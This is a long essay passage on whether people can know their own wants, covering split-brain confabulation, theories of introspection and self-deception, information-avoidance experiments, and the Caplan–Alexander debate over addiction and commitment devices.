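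The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes the best-known test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a bird's foot and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked about the shovel, he promptly said he needed it to clean out the chicken shed, because his left hemisphere produced the answer and had not seen the snow.

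Gazzaniga calls the mechanism behind such answers the interpreter and thinks it operates in everyone. He supports this with a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order. People could be right 80 per cent of the time by always guessing the top, but they look for a pattern and are right only 68 per cent of the time.

Researchers now disagree about how divided these patients are. In the 2020 review *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, who come from different sides of the debate, agree that perception is largely split but control of action can remain fairly unified. Patients can report, in words or with either hand, whether something appeared anywhere in view and where it was. When patients in the early studies said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there.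 The reviewers consider the evidence insufficient to decide whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. *Visual integration across fixation* argues for one consciousness, after finding that a patient could still combine information from both sides deliberately, though not automatically.

In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf, Gazzaniga and colleagues (2025) tested four new patients. The three whose corpus callosum had been completely cut showed the classic pattern. With her eyes covered, one woman located a touch correctly on all 26 trials when she answered with the same hand, but on only 4 of 30 with the other. The fourth patient, who still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no sign of division.

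The woman who struggled with the touch task also had trouble copying patterns with coloured blocks when she used her right hand. She said something was wrong with her vision, but then she switched to her left hand and completed most of the patterns quickly. Bekir and colleagues call this an anecdote, because she attempted only two patterns with her right hand and another patient with a complete cut managed the task with either hand. Still, as in the shovel story, she gave a sensible explanation of her own behaviour that was almost certainly false.

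These patients show that a person can sincerely explain an action without access to its cause. This holds whether they have one consciousness or two, and whichever hemisphere we identify with the patient. They don't show how often this happens in people with intact brains, whose speech areas normally receive information from the other hemisphere. Most of the evidence that ordinary people do the same therefore comes from the stocking and photograph studies.

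### Interpreting oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers builds a general theory on findings like these, most fully in his 2011 book *The Opacity of Mind*. He argues that people understand their own minds with the same faculty they use to understand others, and that it evolved for dealing with other people. When the woman wonders whether her friend wants to go home, she looks at the friend's face, listens to what she says and considers how late it is. Carruthers thinks she learns about her own wants in much the same way.

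She has more evidence in her own case because the faculty receives whatever her senses provide, including her inner speech, mental images and bodily feelings. She may hear herself think "I ought to do something useful", picture the food bank and feel a warm glow. But on this theory, the faculty never receives the want itself. Her mind has to interpret the evidence it does have, which it does quickly and unconsciously, so the conclusion seems to her like something she simply knew.

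On Carruthers's theory, people who are wrong about themselves sound like people who are right because both have interpreted the available evidence. The photograph in a participant's hand was misleading evidence. The online essay *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up* describes a procrastinator who fully believes he would rather be studying and privately tries techniques for getting down to work. The theory allows that his belief could be both honest and mistaken.

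On the rival view, people have direct access to at least some of their current desires. The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that the mind has a simple monitoring mechanism. When someone has a desire for water, the mechanism takes that desire as input and produces the belief "I want water". She does not have to infer the desire from her behavior, such as reaching for a glass. Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about what caused it, which they think relies on other mechanisms. If they are right, people's mistakes about why they chose the stockings on the right are not evidence that they were mistaken about which stockings they wanted.

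Nisbett and Wilson accept something close to this distinction. They grant that people know their own sensations, and know more than an observer does about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. They deny only that people have direct access to the processes that produce them. They describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell that shows how people can know their opinion without knowing how they came to hold it. Students who thought they had freely chosen to write an essay against their own opinion usually moved towards the essay's position. They could state their new opinion, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had thought the same.

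Some of the evidence Nisbett and Wilson review also raises doubts about people's reports of their current states. Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed pictures of snakes to people who were afraid of them, while playing what they said was the person's own heartbeat. The recording was fake and never sped up for the snakes. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were not their heartbeats, but did not report being less afraid. Nisbett and Wilson think their fear had fallen without their realising it. But perhaps they were as frightened as before and were just acting more bravely, in which case their reports were correct.

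Simple wants do not help much in deciding between the theories. Carruthers allows that people are directly aware of a dry mouth, and anyone with a dry mouth can easily conclude that she wants water. The theories differ more over wants that come with no distinctive feeling. Choice blindness fits Carruthers's account well but does not refute the other, because participants had to report a choice they had made seconds earlier, and the swap may have interfered with their memory of it.

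Both theories imply some inference in the woman's sentence, so their disagreement matters less here. "I want to volunteer on Saturdays" is about a series of mornings, most of which have not happened yet. Even if she can directly detect a desire she has at dinner on Thursday, she must infer that it will last until Saturday and come back the week after. This supports part of Premise 2, because something besides the want shapes the words, but it does not show that any of the processes involved aims at approval.

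### What the woman could detect

The woman is most likely to detect a motive when it is a plan. If she decided on the way to dinner to impress her friend by mentioning the food bank, she will probably remember that decision. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people often know what they intend to do, and that an observer may not.

Sympathy and the dread of blame are harder, but both tend to produce feelings. She may feel a pang at the thought of people going hungry and a tightness in the stomach when she imagines telling her friend that she stayed in bed. Nobody in the debate denies that she can notice these feelings, but she may misinterpret them, taking a general unease about the conversation for concern about hunger. To check, she could imagine one change at a time. If her wish to volunteer fades when she imagines that her friend will never find out, but survives when she imagines somebody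 else feeding the same people, her friend's opinion probably matters more than she thought. This is a weak test, since the people who heard about Latané and Darley's experiments also imagined the situation and got it wrong.

The wish to believe that she is generous would be especially easy to miss. It could give her the same warm glow as sympathy, and believing she is generous makes sympathy seem the more plausible explanation. Resentment when someone questions her generosity might be a clue, though a person who cares about the hungry may resent that too.

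If she has only learned to repeat remarks that win approval, introspection may reveal nothing, because there may be no plan or feeling for her to notice. She would have to observe herself as she would observe someone else. For a couple of months, she could write down each time she says or thinks that she wants to volunteer, who is with her, and what she does on Saturday. If she says or thinks this mostly at dinner with this friend, that is evidence of social influence, and the friend could draw the same conclusion from her notes.

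## Wants stated to look good or to avoid judgement

If the woman's notes show that she says she wants to volunteer mostly when she is at dinner with one friend, then the friend's company affects what she says. But company can do this in several ways, and not all of them make her statement misleading.

A woman hears her friend describe a morning at the food bank and says, "I want to volunteer on Saturdays." She might be lying and have no intention of going. She might be exaggerating, when she would quite like to help once or twice before Christmas. She might sincerely believe that she longs to help people, when she mostly wants to think of herself as helpful. Or her friend might have given her a want she did not have before. Perhaps she had never thought about food banks until her friend joined one. She then went along for the company, and now cares enough about hungry people that she would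 carry on in a town where nobody knew her.

A woman who picked up a want from her friend conceals nothing when she states it. She may have forgotten where the want came from, but she reports the want itself correctly. A liar conceals what she really wants, and someone who shades the truth conceals part of it. A woman who believes a flattering account of herself unintentionally conceals her motives from her friend and from herself.

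Her notes would expose a lie fairly quickly, because a liar would never turn up on Saturdays. But a woman who wants to think of herself as helpful may turn up just often enough to keep believing it. Premise 3 is that some of the processes behind "I want X" have social aims and that introspection cannot measure their share. It depends mostly on people like this second woman, since a liar knows what she is doing.

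### The case for hidden motives

The writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue in their 2018 book *The Elephant in the Brain* that people hide many of their motives from themselves. People compete for allies, mates and status, but they also punish anyone who competes too openly. The most successful competitors therefore pursue their own advantage while seeming to think only of others, and they are more convincing if they don't know they are doing it. Charitable donors, for example, seldom check which charities do the most good, and they give more readily when other people can see them or when somebody asks in person. This behavior is easier to explain if donors want to be seen helping as well as to help. Simler and Hanson accept that people are sometimes kind, but they think less admirable motives play a larger part than people admit.

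The psychologist Robert Kurzban compares the part of the mind that explains our behaviour to a government's press secretary, who has to defend decisions he didn't make. A press secretary can often do this better if nobody has told him the embarrassing details, because he can then deny them without lying. On this view, when the woman's friend asks why she missed three Saturdays, the answer comes from a part of her mind that is good at sounding reasonable but has poor access to the real reason.

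The evolutionary argument comes from the biologist Robert Trivers, who put it in one sentence of a foreword in 1976. If animals often deceive one another, natural selection will favour those that can spot deception. This will in turn favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives, because they won't give themselves away. Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, thinks Trivers's sentence may contain more insight for its length than any other in the social sciences.

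*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest version of the theory. Von Hippel and Trivers add that lying takes mental effort, which people avoid if they believe what they are saying. Self-deception can also reduce the punishment if someone discovers the truth. Suppose the woman's friend finds out that she has not been to the food bank for two months. If the woman lied about wanting to go, her friend has good reason to be angry, but if she believed it, she can honestly say she meant to go. Von Hippel and Trivers also think that people who overrate themselves can show more confidence than they should, which brings further social advantages. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they appeal to divisions between conscious and unconscious memories, conscious and unconscious attitudes, and automatic and controlled processes.

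Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, defends the theory that the conscious mind exists because of signalling. On this theory, someone who could not signal good intentions would fail socially, and someone who signalled them but never acted on them would convince nobody, so a conscious mind full of noble aims should have some influence over behaviour but not too much. One inspiration was a complaint that many people volunteered to help a small research institute but few followed through when given a project. Alexander admitted to doing the same sort of thing all the time.

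One reader objected that better ways of hiding lies would have been much easier to evolve than consciousness. Another pointed out that some people are openly selfish about their goals. A third compared consciousness to a business park where the public relations department has its headquarters, but where a lot of other work also goes on. A fourth said that, if the idea were right, people should find it easier to follow through when their reputation depends on reaching a goal rather than just on being seen to work towards it. Looking back on their own life, that reader wasn't sure this was true.

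The volunteers who disappeared are not strong evidence for hidden motives, because someone who agrees to help next month gives up nothing today and may sincerely expect to have more time by then. To show that wanting to impress others changes what people believe about themselves, experimenters have to vary how much participants want to impress others and measure whether their beliefs about themselves change.

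### Believing in order to persuade

In an experiment published in 2019, researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. They told half of them, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing others face to face that they had done well. Everyone then privately stated how likely they were to be in the top two of their group of four. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers, so contestants had nothing to gain by exaggerating at this point.

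Contestants put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0 per cent on average, and the others at 57.8 per cent. Since exactly half of the participants could be in the top two, an accurate average would have been 50 per cent. People therefore overrated themselves by nearly 8 points even when they had no prospect of persuading anyone, and having that prospect added about 4 more. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant if the researchers left out one very pessimistic person in the comparison group. A follow-up with 400 people found a larger difference, of 60.8 per cent against 54.4 per cent. The researchers also looked for evidence of other explanations, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying, and found none.

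The second stage tested whether confidence helps. Each contestant saw a ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones for contestants in the top two, and 15 red and 5 black for everyone else. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two, but about a quarter of the contestants got the wrong colour by chance. This let the researchers study changes in confidence that had nothing to do with a contestant's ability or personality. The contestants then met interviewers, who judged how well they had done. Each contestant could say only one sentence, stating how likely they thought they were to be in the top two.

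The interviewers' estimate rose by about 0.32 points for every extra percentage point of a contestant's private confidence. About half of this effect came from the number the contestant stated, and the rest presumably came from how they said it. The prospect of persuading someone raised contestants' confidence by 4 points, which would raise an interviewer's estimate by a little over 1 point.

One result does not fit the theory. Because self-deception is supposed to be most useful against people who can detect deception, the researchers expected confidence to matter more to interviewers who had taken a short tutorial on spotting lies. For these interviewers, the estimated effect of confidence was negative but not significantly different from zero.

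Similarly, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants were more likely to overestimate their performance if they expected to have to persuade others, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that was likely to bring good news. This suggests one way a flattering belief could form unintentionally. The woman might remember the two Saturdays she went to the food bank and never count the ones she missed.

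People may have habits of praising their own intelligence that don't extend to other subjects. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to sides. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had heard an hour of arguments from both sides, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. An earlier version (2019) also reports a change in the debaters' willingness to donate money.

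The donations reflect wants more directly than the beliefs do, because they concern what a debater would like to happen. A debater who has argued for a cause all afternoon may sincerely want to support it that evening, even though she would have supported the other side if the draw had assigned her to it. In that case her want is real, but it came from a task that required her to persuade people.

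### One belief or two

Pinker accepts the theory of self-deception when there is an audience to fool, but thinks psychologists apply it too freely. He argues that a person deceives herself only if her mind holds two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one slanted, and the part with the accurate one controls what the other part learns. The slanted representation impresses the audience, while the accurate one keeps her in touch with reality. If she has only a slanted representation, she is mistaken rather than self-deceived, like a thermostat that reads two degrees too high.

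The experiments on confidence show that people's beliefs become slanted, but not that an accurate belief survives elsewhere in the mind. If one did, we might expect people to use it when accuracy earned them money, yet the contestants and the debaters both gave slanted answers even then. A defender of the theory could reply that the accurate belief guides other decisions, such as whether to take a risk that depends on the person's real ability. Until someone finds such a decision, a single biased belief explains the results just as well.

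The difference affects how divided we should think the mind is. If one part knew the truth and hid it from the rest, it would be acting on information of its own, which is one mark of a sub-agent. A single belief could drift towards whatever is useful to say without any such part. That drift could still make the woman's sentence misleading, and she would be even less likely to find out, because her mind would contain no accurate record to discover.

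Pinker also rejects the idea that people overrate their chances to motivate themselves. Suppose a venture has a 35 per cent chance of success and is worth trying, but someone only tries things she thinks are more than 50 per cent likely to succeed. Evolution could have made her believe the chance is 70 per cent, but it would have done better to lower her threshold to 30 per cent, because a false belief will also mislead her when she uses it for something else. Pinker compares this to a man who always dresses too warmly and adjusts his thermometer to read higher. He will then dress more suitably, but one night he will leave his plants outside to freeze.

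A false belief about one's own wants can be useful around other people, because they respond to what a person seems to believe and cannot see the rule she acts on. A friend at dinner can be impressed by a woman's conviction that she wants to volunteer, even if the conviction is false. If she only needed to get out of bed more often on Saturdays, a stronger habit of getting up would be enough, without any false beliefs.

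### Acting so as to think well of oneself

People also seem to want a good opinion of themselves when there is nobody to impress. Economists call one version of this idea self-signalling. In a model by Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec, a person does not know exactly how generous, disciplined or healthy she is, so she learns about these traits from her own actions. She chooses an action partly for its results and partly for what she will learn about herself from it. Bodner and Prelec call the value of what she learns diagnostic utility.

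Suppose that, apart from any effect on her opinion of herself, a Saturday at home is worth 5 to the woman and a Saturday volunteering at the food bank is worth 3. If volunteering would raise her opinion of her own generosity by an amount worth 2 to her, and staying home would lower it by the same amount, then volunteering is worth 5 in total and staying home is worth 3. She volunteers, even though she would stay home if she already knew for certain how generous she was.

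But if she realises that she went to the food bank for the sake of the good news, the visit should no longer count as good news. Bodner and Prelec allow for people who make this correction and for people who take their own actions at face value. Only the second group gets the full benefit, so self-signalling works best for someone who doesn't examine her motives closely.

In an experiment published in 1984 by the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, participants held an arm in painfully cold water for as long as they could, then exercised and tried again. Between attempts, the experimenters told them that there are two types of heart, one of which goes with a long life. Some heard that people with the healthier type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it for less time. Participants tended to shift their times in the direction that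 suggested a healthy heart, although doing so could not change which type they had. Most denied having tried to do this, and those who denied it were more inclined than those who admitted it to conclude that their hearts were healthy.

The woman can still have a utility function, since the totals of 5 and 3 rank her options, but diagnostic utility makes her testimony less reliable. If she says she wants to volunteer because people are hungry, she leaves out the diagnostic utility that made the difference, and under the model she has a reason not to notice it.

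### Choosing not to know

People can also protect their self-image by avoiding information. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether generosity in experiments is really evidence of concern for other people. They used a simple game in which one player chooses between two payments for herself and a stranger. In some sessions, a coin toss decided which of two versions she was playing:

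| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the stranger | $6 for her, $5 for the stranger |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the stranger | $5 for her, $1 for the stranger |

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, summarise an experiment in which people chose between two ways of dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Option A always paid the chooser a dollar more. When choosers knew from the start that their interests conflicted with the stranger's, 74 per cent took the equal split. In another version, choosers didn't know what option A would do to the stranger, but could find out for free by clicking a button. About half didn't click, and only 37 per cent of those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's took the equal split.

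Larson and Capra suspected that some people had skipped the click out of laziness or impatience. They replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the stranger's payments, so that looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share choosing the equal split fell from 78 to 22 per cent, and 53 per cent of choosers opened the folder that kept the stranger's payments hidden. These percentages are rough because the experiment had only 54 students, half of whom made no choice that affected anyone.

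The average effect across many studies is smaller. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of this experiment. Forty per cent avoided information about how their choice would affect others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically, compared with a 37-point drop in the original study. Vu and colleagues consider the results consistent with people looking for excuses that let them keep a good opinion of themselves.

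Refusing to look is also hard to reconcile with a utility function over the payments alone. Suppose a woman would choose the equal split if she knew that interests conflicted. If she looks, she has an even chance of getting $5 each or $6 for herself and $5 for the stranger. If she takes Option A without looking, she has an even chance of $6 and $1 or $6 and $5. The two gambles differ only in that one contains the equal split where the other contains $6 and $1, and she prefers the equal split. Independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, therefore implies that she should look. Her choices become coherent if we treat $6 and $1 taken knowingly as a different outcome from the same payments taken in ignorance. This is reasonable if knowing would make her feel guilty, but hard to justify if she just didn't bother to click.

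### How much of it is about image?

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, separated guilt from indifference and laziness by running the same game twice and changing only who received the money. In the usual version, the chooser could gain at the stranger's expense. In the new version, both payments went to other people, so the chooser had no selfish option to hide from herself. She could find out the facts and act fairly at no cost to herself, so any avoidance that remained must have had a cause other than concern for her image.

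| | Avoided information, own money at stake | Avoided information, only others' money at stake | Share of avoidance due to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (online) | 67% | 55% | 19% |
| Study 2 (online) | 72% | 55% | 24% |
| Study 3 (online) | 65% | 52% | 22% |
| Study 4 (students) | 62% | 41% | 34% |

The last column is the difference between the first two columns as a proportion of the first, apart from rounding. Exley and Kessler regard these shares as upper limits. Earlier researchers usually compared how many people avoided information with how many chose selfishly when they knew the facts. That method would have attributed 51 to 56 per cent of the avoidance in the first three studies to image, more than twice the share in the table.

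Further versions of the game gave some idea of the other causes. When the payments no longer required trading one person's interests against another's, avoidance fell by 7 to 12 percentage points among people choosing for others. Avoidance fell most when people had to decide explicitly whether to see the information before they could choose an option, from 47 to 25 per cent among those with their own money at stake and from 45 to 20 per cent among the rest. Many people had apparently skipped the information because they were confused, inattentive or in a hurry. They weren't indifferent to the stranger, since more than 90 per cent chose the option better for others when they knew the facts and it cost them nothing.

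Suppose the food bank emails the woman a link to Saturday's rota so that she can see whether it has enough helpers, and she never opens the link. If her case resembles these experiments, it is more likely that she was busy, or put it off and forgot, than that she was protecting her image of herself. The more cynical explanation may well be true of her, though, because she could not enjoy her lie-in if she knew that the food bank was short of people.

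The same experiments do support Premise 3. Between a fifth and a third of the avoidance came from concern about image. The choices were anonymous, so people were probably protecting their image of themselves. The comparison also shows how hard it would be for the woman to judge her own motives. Exley and Kessler could estimate the share across thousands of choices by comparing two groups, but they could not tell which of the people who refused to look did so to protect their image.

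### What people say when nobody will know

Lying and shading are easier to measure than self-deception, because people who know the truth may admit it if nobody can trace the answer back to them. In a list experiment, a researcher gives one group four harmless statements and asks each person how many are true of them, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list with a sensitive statement added, such as "I would rather stay at home than help a charity." If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 30 per cent of people. If only 20 per cent admit to it when asked directly, about 10 per cent are presumably hiding it.

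The political scientists Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor reviewed thirty years of these experiments in 2020. They concluded that people usually shade their answers less than researchers had feared, and on some topics hardly at all. They suggest that a person shades an answer only if she is thinking of someone whose opinion matters to her, expects that person to learn what she said, and believes the wrong answer would have bad consequences for her. Political surveys often don't meet these conditions, because the respondent will never see the interviewer again. The woman's dinner meets all of them, so she may shade the truth more with her friend than people do in surveys.

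People may also misrepresent their failures to look better. The economist Bryan Caplan interprets much talk of weak self-control this way, since "I can't" sounds better than "I don't want to". But list experiments cannot detect a flattering account that a person sincerely believes, because that person would give the same answer in private. A small gap between public and private answers is therefore compatible with a great deal of self-deception.

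People are, on average, somewhat more generous when others can see what they do. Some psychologists claimed that even a picture of a pair of eyes could have this effect, for instance by making people put more money in an office honesty box. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the experiments on generosity in 2017, they found no reliable increase. This suggests that people don't have a process that responds to the slightest hint of an observer.

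People can have social motives even when they have no audience. Jillian Jordan and David Rand, whose account of moral habits predicts that concern for reputation should persist in private, tested this in 2020 with people's outrage at a selfish stranger. Their participants were anonymous and would not meet again. If outrage serves to show that a person is trustworthy, it should be less useful to someone who has a better way to show this. The participants did express less outrage when they could demonstrate their trustworthiness by sharing money. They were probably angry about the selfishness itself and not thinking about impressing anyone, but the strength of their anger depended on whether they had another way to show they were trustworthy, which would matter only to an observer.

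### The origin of a want and its content

Even a complete account of why outrage or generosity evolved would not tell us what an angry or generous person wants. The content of a want is whatever would satisfy it, which can differ from the reason the want evolved. Parents' love for their children evolved because it helped to spread the parents' genes, but a father who sits up all night with a sick daughter wants her to get better. He may never have thought about his genes, and he might do the same for an adopted child. Likewise, if generosity evolved because generous people attract allies, it does not follow that a woman who volunteers is trying to attract any.

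Natural selection gives us a reason to expect some sincere wants. Suppose one version of a gene makes people want to help their relatives and also to be known for it, while another makes them want only to be known for it. People with the second version will look for the easiest way to seem helpful, so their relatives, who often carry the same gene, will get less help. The first version should therefore spread. The argument is weaker for strangers, who are no more likely than anyone else to share the gene. But people look for friends who will still be kind when nobody is watching, and if they can sometimes tell who is faking, selection could also favor a sincere want to help strangers.

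A cynic can accept the distinction and reply that in many cases the content of the want is social too. Whether that is true of the woman depends on what would satisfy her. She seems to have wanted admiration if her enthusiasm fades as soon as her friend has admired her for it, and returns when she meets someone new who might admire her. If it fades only when the food bank has enough volunteers, she seems to have wanted what she said she wanted. The cynic's reply is fair, but the cynic must now show what makes this woman's enthusiasm start and stop, and a story about our ancestors can't show that.

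A person may want both to be admired and to see hungry people fed. She will volunteer most eagerly when a friend is on the same shift, but will still go when the friend is away. One want can also replace the other over time. Many people take up a good cause for the company or the credit and come to care about it for itself, and a few who cared about it at first go on only because they have become known for it. In both cases, the person could say "I want to volunteer" throughout, even though what she meant by it had changed.

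## When people act against what they say they want

A man tells his wife that he wants to stop drinking, and that evening he drinks. If he does so while judging that it would be best to stop, philosophers call this akrasia. A woman who says she wants to help at a food bank but stays at home loses little, whereas the drinker may lose his marriage, his job and his health. So if he doesn't really want to stop, we need some other explanation for why he says he does, year after year.

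### Two theories of the drinker

In *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up*, Alexander describes two explanations for why a man who says he wants to stop drinking keeps drinking. According to the Naive Theory, he really wants to stop, but some force in his unconscious mind takes control of his actions. According to the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink, and he says (and perhaps believes) otherwise because people then blame him less.

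Caplan defends the second. In a post on the economics website Econlib (2007), he imagines a man who has lost his wife and children because he sincerely prefers alcohol to them. The man will horrify people if he admits this, but some will pity him if he says he was a fool, and he can go on drinking either way. In another Econlib post (2018), Caplan compares "I can't stop drinking" to the polite excuse "I can't come to your party".

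The man would express regret whether or not he felt any, which is a good reason not to rely on what he says. But that isn't evidence that he prefers to drink, because a man who wanted to stop would say the same things. To support the Cynic's Theory, Caplan has to look at what drinkers do.

### What a threat would show

Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, builds on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's argument that a diagnosis of mental illness is a moral judgment in medical language. Caplan restates this argument in terms of consumer theory, which explains what people do by their preferences and constraints. Flu and paralysis are constraints, because they reduce what a person can do. Alcoholism, in Caplan's view, is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things.

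For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes the Gun-to-the-Head Test. If a drinker would stop when threatened with a gun, Caplan concludes that he was able to stop all along and preferred not to. A paralysed man would not get up and walk even at gunpoint. Caplan adds that drinkers and drug users respond to much milder incentives. People buy less of a hard drug when its price rises, and many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will give them up for a moderate payment.

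Critics reply that, by this test, some injured or sick people would count as healthy. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that a man with a broken foot might climb stairs at gunpoint, and nobody would conclude that his foot was fine. Another reader, quoted on Econlib (2006), suspected that a threat would produce only a short burst of normal behaviour, much as a sick person may briefly find unusual strength and then collapse.

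Alexander's reply, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, questions the division into preferences and constraints. He compares Alice, who has depression and attention deficit disorder, with Bob, an energetic executive who has the flu. This week both are missing work, failing to concentrate and lying in bed, and both wish they could do more. Alexander asks why we should say that Alice has odd preferences but Bob has a constraint. He raises the same question about someone who works badly after one hour of sleep, because that person lacks a resource but also cares more than usual about going home for a nap.

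Caplan answers in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that a physical illness can change both what a person can do and what he prefers. Someone with flu may prefer to stay in bed, but he also can't lift as much as he could last week. This is a fair answer about Bob, but it leaves open whether "preference" usefully describes the other cases. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that even if we can reduce behaviour to preferences and constraints, this may not be the best way to understand it.

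Readers of Alexander's essay argued over an example of this problem, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly checks his front door. One suggested, on Caplan's behalf, that the man has an ordinary dislike of unlocked doors and an extreme preference for certainty. Others objected that some people with the disorder need to turn the lock exactly nine times and are distressed by eleven, although eleven checks should make them more certain. We could say that these people prefer the number nine, but by the same method we could say that a willow prefers to lean with the wind.

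For the drinker, the larger difficulty is that the Naive Theory also predicts that he would stop at gunpoint. On that theory, something other than his considered wish usually controls his hand, but he is still physically able to put down the glass. The force controlling his hand could be too weak to overcome the fear of death. The test is therefore evidence that he can stop, but not that he doesn't want to.

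Alexander thinks the Cynic's Theory becomes far-fetched when we follow a drinker for several years. He describes a man who gives up alcohol, goes to Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, and then gets drunk after a terrible day. The man is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and when he recovers he goes back to his meetings. If all this were a cover for a preference for drinking, he would have made an enormous effort to excuse a single night. Alexander made the case up as a typical one, so it counts against the theory only to the extent that real drinkers behave this way.

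Caplan does allow that theories of multiple selves might fit a moderate drug user who says he wants to quit, though not a hard-core addict who only wants to be left alone. Alexander replies that this concedes almost everything, because most people with addictions or mental disorders want to be rid of them, or at least of the worst parts. Both claims depend on how many people are in each group, and counting those who say they want to quit won't settle that if Caplan is right about why they say so.

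### Whether the theories describe the same facts

Alexander once found the Cynic's Theory plausible, but he came to think that it differs from the Naive Theory only in its labels. His own procrastination suggests to him that the conscious mind isn't the part that prefers the drink, because he never thinks to himself that he loves browsing Reddit but will trick everyone into believing he would rather study. So the Cynic has to say that the conscious mind believes its own excuses.

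Both theories agree that the man's conscious mind produces his words and his unconscious mind produces his drinking. They disagree about which preference is real. In the Naive Theory, the conscious preference is real and the unconscious mind hijacks his actions, while in the Cynic's Theory, the unconscious preference is real and the conscious mind hijacks his thoughts. Alexander isn't surprised that economists favour the Cynic's Theory, because they study transactions, which depend on what people do.

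The argument works only against a Cynic who accepts that the drinker deceives himself. The man in Caplan's example might know that he prefers whiskey to his family. Calling his preference "real" or "unreal" doesn't change whether he knows this.

Even if the drinker is deceiving himself, we can distinguish the two theories by what they predict he would do in other circumstances, such as after moving to a town where people admire heavy drinkers. If his stated wish to stop serves only to soften blame, it should fade once he has settled in. If he wants to stop for his own reasons, he should keep trying, even though his new neighbours think him odd.

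Alexander's attempts to stop procrastinating also count against the equivalence. Some of the remedies he tried in private worked, and in those cases his conscious preference affected his actions as well as his words. He acknowledges that readers have to take his word for this and that he could be saying it to look good.

His example suggests a test. A person who only wants to seem eager to stop shouldn't be willing to pay, in private, for something that will actually make him stop. The payment has to be private because a public one may impress people. It has to buy something effective because a man who is deceiving himself might buy a self-help book to preserve his self-image, but he would have no such reason to buy a lock he couldn't open.

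### Paying to bind oneself

Economists call such a lock a commitment device, a way for people to restrict their own future choices or penalize some of them. In 2007, Caplan welcomed a new one from Yale, StickK, as a test of his theory. It lets people sign contracts under which they lose money if they miss a goal. If millions of people really struggled with self-control, he reasoned, they should be eager to sign up. By 2014, StickK's users had put about $17 million at stake (Econlib, 2014). Caplan thought this was impressive for a start-up but tiny for a country, and concluded that there is little demand for self-control.

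Alexander objects that this doesn't favour either theory. If a drinker's unconscious mind controls whether he drinks, it may also control whether he signs a contract to stop. The Naive Theory would therefore also predict low demand for such contracts, unless the conscious mind has more power over signing them than over drinking. However, the Cynic has to explain why some people do sign.

Researchers have found that many people sign a commitment contract when offered one directly. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) cite a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch in which 37 of 51 business students imposed binding deadlines on themselves for their coursework. Students who wanted only to keep their options open would not have set any deadlines. The deadlines improved their work, although the students did not always choose the best ones.

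*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes a trial with a rural bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients got no financial reward for giving up access to their money. Even so, 202 of them, or 28 per cent, opened one. Most of these also bought a locked coin box to which only the bank had a key.

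After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients chosen to be offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. The difference was 81 per cent of what clients had held at the start.

The smoking trial by Giné and colleagues is closer to the drinker's case. Employees of the same bank approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group a contract to quit. Smokers who accepted the contract deposited money in an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and otherwise the bank gave it to charity. Eleven per cent accepted, and they deposited an average of 550 pesos, about a fifth of a month's income and roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months.

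Six months after the contracts had ended, the experimenters gave everyone a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those who had not, an improvement of more than a third. Yet 66 per cent of those who signed had failed the test that decided what happened to their money. (Karlan was also the president of StickK, and Zinman one of its advisers, as their article discloses.)

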